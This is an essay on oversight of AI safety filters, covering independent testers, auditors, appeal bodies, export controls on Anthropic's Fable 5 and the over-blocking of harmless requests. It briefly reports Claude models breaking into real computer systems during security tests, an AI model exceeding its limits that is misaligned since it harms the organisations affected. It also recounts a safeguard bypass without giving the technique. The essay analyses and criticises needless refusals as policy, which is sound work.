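Independent testers can look like attackers. To measure how often a biology filter blocks harmless questions, a researcher has to send thousands of biology questions, many of them close to what the filter is meant to block. A developer that watches for such probing may ban the researcher's account, and its terms of service may forbid the research altogether. In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption to protect this kind of work. The Office declined to recommend one, mainly because it thought the obstacle was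 the companies' control of their own services, not copyright law.

The usual proposal is a safe harbor, a promise by the developer not to sue or ban people who test its system in good faith. Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman, Ruth Appel and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose combining it with a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body that passes each report to every developer it may affect. Sharing reports this way would be especially useful for filters, because developers share so many of them. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research, which binds only the companies that adopt it.

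The EU's code of practice goes further for the most capable models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent testers free access, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against testers who follow certain rules, such as not using private user data. They also promise that they normally won't delay publication by more than 30 working days. This is close to what the university team would want for an output filter. But the promise covers only research on severe, large-scale risks, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether the same filter blocks news about transgender people.

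Deeper access can also cause harm. In 2026 Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in outside organizations' environments. Anthropic now asks every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of precautions, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Such conditions are reasonable for a model that can attack computers, but there is much less reason to attach them to a study of needless refusals, which a researcher can usually carry out with the filter on and a list of harmless questions.

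Training data needs a different arrangement because the removed texts may be dangerous, private or copyrighted. A developer could let researchers read random samples of these texts on its own computers and take away only their counts. This would be safe for most filters, and for a weapons filter the developer could limit access to researchers it has vetted. The researchers should still draw the samples themselves.

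### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A tester who depends on a developer for money or access has a reason to judge it leniently. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

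AI companies still mostly choose their own auditors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it did not do so for the August report. Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. Anthropic did have one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the draft with access to internal messages and code. The company published the review's criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had removed all mention of an important incident. These criticisms are useful, and few outsiders have ever had such access, but a company's own model is not an independent auditor.

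METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report, with an account of how they differ. The first covers the report as METR originally received it, and the second anticipates Anthropic's changes. METR recommends that readers use the first. Publishing both is a simple safeguard against pressure from the company under review, because readers can still see the original criticism if the company persuades the reviewer to soften it.

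*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from a new institute called AVERI, proposes grading audits by how much assurance they give. At the lowest of its four levels, an auditor works for a limited time and must take much of what the company says on trust. At the highest, the audit should be able to rule out deliberate deception. A grade would help readers judge a filter audit, because "independently tested" can mean anything from a week of questions to full access to the removed texts.

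The Gujarat design would be fairly easy to copy for filters. Developers could pay into a common fund, which would assign an auditor at random and pay it a fixed fee. The auditor would draw its own sample of 300 documents on each important subject, compare the classifier's totals with the model's traffic, and publish the results without the developer's approval. A second team could then reread some of the documents. With 20 subjects, the sample would total 6,000 documents, which a small team could read in a few weeks at a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model.

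## Appeal and review by outside bodies

An auditor can test a filter without having the power to change it. If an auditor finds that a biology filter blocks a third of all harmless questions about malaria, the auditor can publish the figure, but the developer doesn't have to act on it. A reviewer with enforcement power could make the developer answer a blocked question or rewrite the rule that blocked it, or could keep a model off the market until the filter works.

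These powers are much more useful for output filters than for data filters, because a developer can't easily add back what it removed from the data once the model is trained. Reviewers of a data filter should therefore see its criteria before training starts.

### Five kinds of reviewer

An appeal panel hears complaints about individual decisions. A government institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models for the state. An expert committee reads sensitive material in confidence. A citizens' panel is made up of ordinary people chosen by lot, like a jury.

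| Reviewer | Independence | Expertise | Access | Power to bind | Material that can't be published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal panel | Depends on who pays | Good on rules, weaker on science | Cases users bring, plus what the developer sends | Over single decisions, if a law or the developer grants it | Only with vetted members |
| Government institute | From developers, but not from politicians | High | Deep, but often voluntary | Usually none, though its government may act | Yes |
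| Court | High | Low, so it relies on expert witnesses | Can order disclosure | Yes | Yes, in closed hearings |
| Confidential expert committee | Depends on who picks the members | High | Deep, if the developer cooperates | Usually advice only | Yes |
| Citizens' panel | High, if an outsider runs it | Low on facts, good on values | Summaries | Usually none | No |

The reviewers best able to judge a dangerous text seldom have the authority to enforce their judgment. A court does, but a judge deciding whether a virus protocol is dangerous will depend on experts. A citizens' panel can't read the protocol, but it could still decide how many harmless questions are worth blocking to stop a dangerous one, since that isn't a scientific question.

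Government institutes rely on companies to grant access voluntarily, which is a serious weakness. Anthropic gave British government testers early safeguards and classifier data in 2025. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company later kept a new model out of their pre-release tests. The testers could still examine the model after launch, but by then any fault they found would already have reached the public.

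### The H5N1 papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu is the best-known case of a confidential committee deciding how to handle an information hazard. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each used H5N1 genes to make a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government, which had helped pay for both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them.

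Only Fouchier's paper still divided the board when it reversed its advice in March 2012. Several things had changed since December:

- The revised papers were clearer about the danger. Fouchier explained that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air.
- The board heard more about the benefits, including for people who watch wild viruses for dangerous mutations. It also received a classified briefing on the risk of misuse.
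- The plan to share the missing details only with trusted scientists turned out to be unworkable, partly because of export control and freedom of information laws.
- A meeting of mostly flu researchers at the World Health Organization had come out in favor of full publication.
- The US government had just issued a new policy for overseeing such research.

Only some of this was evidence about how dangerous the papers were. Because the sharing plan failed, the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing very little, so a member could have changed their vote without changing their mind about the risk.

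Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, later complained that officials had chosen speakers and an agenda that favored publication. Outsiders could not properly judge his complaint because they had not heard the confidential evidence. Closed expert review can correct a mistake quickly, but its verdict depends heavily on who supplies the evidence. An expert committee on AI filters should therefore hear from critics who think a filter is too broad as well as from those who think it is too weak. It could also publish its vote and general reasons, as the flu board did, which would partly meet Thompson's call for open debate about decisions to keep secrets.

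The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back while it deliberated. The Dutch government had more direct power. It required Fouchier to get an export license before sending his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the license in April 2012.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians. According to the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts, whether the board hears the case in depth, in an emergency, or summarily after Meta has admitted a mistake.

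The Board reports that users had sent it more than a million appeals by the end of 2021. It published 20 decisions that year and overturned Meta in 14 of them. In 2023 it issued 53 decisions and overturned Meta's original decision about 90% of the time.

The Board's 90% overturn rate overstates how often Meta is wrong, because the Board chooses difficult and important cases and its summary decisions cover only posts on which Meta had already reversed its decision. A random sample of removals would give a much better estimate of Meta's error rate. The figures do show that a panel can disagree with the company that pays for it.

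The Board has less power over Meta's rules. It can recommend changes, and Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). But Meta can reject them. In 2023 the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video but rejected the Board's recommendation to suspend his accounts.

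Meta can also change its rules without asking the Board. In January 2025 it announced the end of its US fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board criticized the overhaul three months later (The Star, *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). An AI developer could likewise let a similar panel correct individual blocks while keeping full control of the filtering criteria, which matter much more.

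Meta also decides what the Board may work on. In late 2025, users still had no regular way to appeal account suspensions to the Board, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*. The Board would like to advise AI companies, but Quartz (2026) reports that this would require changes to the Board's legal documents and that Meta has not moved forward with them.

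A panel modeled on the Board would suit some AI filters better than others. A ruling that takes three months may still help someone who wants a removed post restored, but not a nurse who needed an answer during a shift. The panel should therefore choose cases that test rules applying to all users, and have the power to change them.

### Remedies under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, gives users remedies that companies must provide. For example, according to the text of the act from the Council of the European Union, if a social network removes a doctor's post about drug overdoses, it must tell the doctor what it did, which facts and rule it relied on, whether software was involved and how to challenge the decision.

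The doctor then has at least six months to complain to the network for free, and the network can't use software alone to decide the complaint. The doctor can also take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the body's decision doesn't bind them, and the doctor can still go to court.

Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaints systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong, but the appeals did correct many mistakes.

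The outside bodies handle far fewer cases, and their results are harder to interpret. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that one body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights.) But platforms often failed to send the disputed post. Of the cases where User Rights needed a restricted post from the platform, it decided 66% with information missing, nearly always in the user's favor. The high rate therefore partly reflects platforms' failure to cooperate.

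Compliance also varied by company. TikTok's final handling of the content matched User Rights' recommendations in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Meta obeys its own Oversight Board's rulings on posts, but it mostly didn't follow the decisions of User Rights, which is legally certified but cannot make binding decisions.

#### Whether the act covers chatbots

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to designate ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This subjects ChatGPT to some of the act's strictest rules, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

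Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks of its service, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations never involve a web search. It is still unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat, although OpenAI may have to include chat in its risk assessments as a "related system".

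The designation doesn't give someone whose question is blocked the same remedies as the doctor. The rights to complain and to use outside dispute settlement apply to online platforms, which are a separate category from search engines. The duty to give reasons applies to services that store users' content, and it covers restrictions on information that the *user* provided. A user could argue that a question is such information, but that argument is weak when the complaint is about a fact missing from the model's answer.

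Researchers gain more from the designation than individual users do. The risks OpenAI must assess include harm to fundamental rights, which in the EU include freedom of expression and information. An approved researcher could therefore ask for data on how often ChatGPT blocks harmless questions and how often it gives dangerous answers. This access would be broader than what testers of severe risks are promised under the EU's code of practice.

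### The export controls on Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a model off the market because of a weakness in its filter. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of such controls to AI models unprecedented.

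#### Two accounts of the same week

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. One senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

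Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor. The company tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do everything the Amazon report had demonstrated with Fable. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others with the report could repeat the test. The repair, a new classifier aimed at one behavior, also fits a minor bypass better than one that defeated all of the model's safeguards. But the public could not settle whether the bypass was minor without Amazon's report.

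The most detailed official explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licenses, did not have to approve the letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the government making major policy through private letters to single companies.

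#### Testing the revised filter

Anthropic trained a new classifier while working with the government, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI testers examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

If the testers thought the same of the old safeguards, their verdict doesn't explain why the government banned the model with one set and allowed it with the other. CAISI seems not to have published its findings. The news page of NIST, which houses CAISI, lists evaluations of several Chinese models but none of Fable's filter.

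When the government withdrew the controls on June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say which change had led to the decision. The filter may not have been the only reason. A letter from Lutnick reportedly said that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on future releases and tell it about malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

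The stronger filter caused more fallbacks on users' harmless coding requests. Anthropic gave a figure for how well the new classifier blocked the bypass but not for how many more harmless requests it caught.

### Reviewers who look only for misses

A reviewer who counts only the harmful requests a filter misses has no reason to stop asking for a stricter one, because a filter that blocks every request misses none. The table shows three settings of an imaginary filter on 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful. As before, a needless block costs a user one dollar.

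| Setting | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost if a harmful answer does $10,000 of harm | Total cost if it does $1 million of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10 | 20,000 | $120,000 | $10.02 million |
| Medium | 4 | 60,000 | $100,000 | $4.06 million |
| Strict | 2 | 400,000 | $420,000 | $2.4 million |

Moving from medium to strict prevents two harmful answers and blocks 340,000 more harmless requests. If each blocked request does $1 of harm, the change is worthwhile only if each harmful answer does more than $170,000 of harm. A reviewer who counts only missed harmful answers will choose strict even if each does $10,000 of harm, while one who counts only users' complaints will choose loose even if each does $1 million. Strict may well be right for a weapon that could kill millions, but a reviewer can't know that without looking at the third column.

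Reviewers have several reasons to look mainly for harmful content that a filter misses, rather than legitimate requests it refuses. Getting past a filter is a more impressive result for a tester than finding 500 needless refusals. An official who allows a model that helps an attacker may lose their job, but is unlikely to be blamed if excessive filtering delays a vaccine by a year. Economists have made the same complaint about drug regulators since the 1970s.

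Anthropic's plans after the ban have the same bias. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The proposed scale has four parts:

- how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily people can find it

This is a good way to stop officials and companies from treating a trivial bypass as an emergency, and the first part sensibly counts only harm that a block would prevent. But none of the four parts measures how much a repair would hinder honest users. Anthropic also opened a program for researchers to report ways around Fable's cybersecurity filter and promised the government early access to future models and safeguards, but it announced no similar program for reporting needless blocks.

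So far, most of the pressure against over-blocking has come from customers. That works well for programmers, who are numerous and pay a lot, but much less well for speakers of a dialect or a small charity.

The EU's dispute bodies avoid this bias because people can challenge a platform both for removing a post and for leaving up one they reported. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52% of decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave content up in the cases it could review, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A body that heard only one kind of complaint would have concluded that platforms remove too much or too little, depending on which kind it heard.

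Whenever a government institute tests a filter against attacks, it could also run a fixed set of harmless questions written by doctors, programmers and others whose work involves the filtered subject. It could then publish the share of attacks the filter missed and the share of harmless questions it blocked. Before asking for a stricter filter, the institute would have to estimate how many more harmless questions the change would block. This would add little work and would not help attackers.

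### Asking the public about a model's rules

Experts can estimate how often a filter makes each kind of error, but they have no special authority to decide how many needless blocks are acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried asking the public about their models' rules.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model was about as helpful and harmless as one trained on Anthropic's constitution and showed less social bias on a standard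 test. Anthropic later added a principle on disability from this work to the constitution for Claude 3.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge answers to difficult prompts and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It made some changes to the Model Spec as a result and rejected others.

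These exercises had some influence, but the company chose the questions and kept the final decision. They also dealt with general behavior, so they give little guidance on where to set a biology filter's threshold. Larger surveys can be even less specific. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, and 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. That doesn't show whether they would accept a filter that makes an attack less likely but slows medical research.

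A citizens' panel could answer that question if someone put it plainly. Its members could spend a weekend hearing from a virologist, a patient and a security official, then choose between filters with known error rates, such as the three in the table. They would not need to see a dangerous protocol. The developer or a regulator would have to promise in advance to follow the panel's choice or explain publicly why not, because otherwise the panel would only measure opinion, though more carefully than a poll does.

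### Capture, delay and state pressure

Critics of outside review worry that reviewers will come to serve the people they review. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta gave the Board $130 million at its launch, $150 million in 2022 and at least $30 million a year after that. The Board still often overturns Meta's decisions, so the funding hasn't made it defer to the company in individual cases. The funding is more likely to affect what the Board may review, which Meta controls. A long-term fund that Meta can't withdraw and a charter that it can't change alone would help with the problems of both funding and scope.

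Politicians can also capture a reviewer. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June order and later announced Fable's approval, so its testers work for the person who makes the decision. Competitors may also try to use a reviewer. Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass, sells its own AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it had reasons to want Fable to succeed. Either kind of influence would be easier to see if testers published their findings before the minister or secretary decided.

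Delay is a more practical objection. For nearly three weeks, the June ban kept Fable from everyone, including people who used it to protect computer systems. Dozens of cybersecurity experts signed a letter against the ban, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026). If every change to a filter needed approval, developers would also be slower to fix false positives.

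But a model can stay in use during review. A government worried about one weakness could order the developer to send the affected requests to a weaker model while testers examine the filter, and could give the order an expiry date. Most other reviews can happen after launch because developers can change an output filter quickly. Only a data filter or the publication of a model's weights calls for review in advance, since neither is easy to undo.

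The most serious objection is that a government with power over filters can use it to control speech. The June order concerned hacking, but officials could make similar threats over political answers. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models. Even a company that expected to win in court might loosen or tighten a political filter to avoid losing its main product for three weeks.

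Courts offer some protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress speech. But people can't sue over coercion they don't know about. The Export Control Reform Act, one of the laws behind the June letter, exempts decisions like the one in that letter from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the law allows, but the case could take months.

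Limiting the government's power by subject would be better than banning all government review. A ban would be safer for political speech, but it would leave the developer as the only judge of whether its weapons filter works. A law could let officials order changes to filters for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and for serious cyberattacks, and forbid them to demand any other changes except under ordinary law. Each order would be in writing, with reasons that a judge could review quickly and, if necessary, in private. The government would publish the order's existence, subject and expiry date at once, even if it had to delay publishing details of the filter's weakness.
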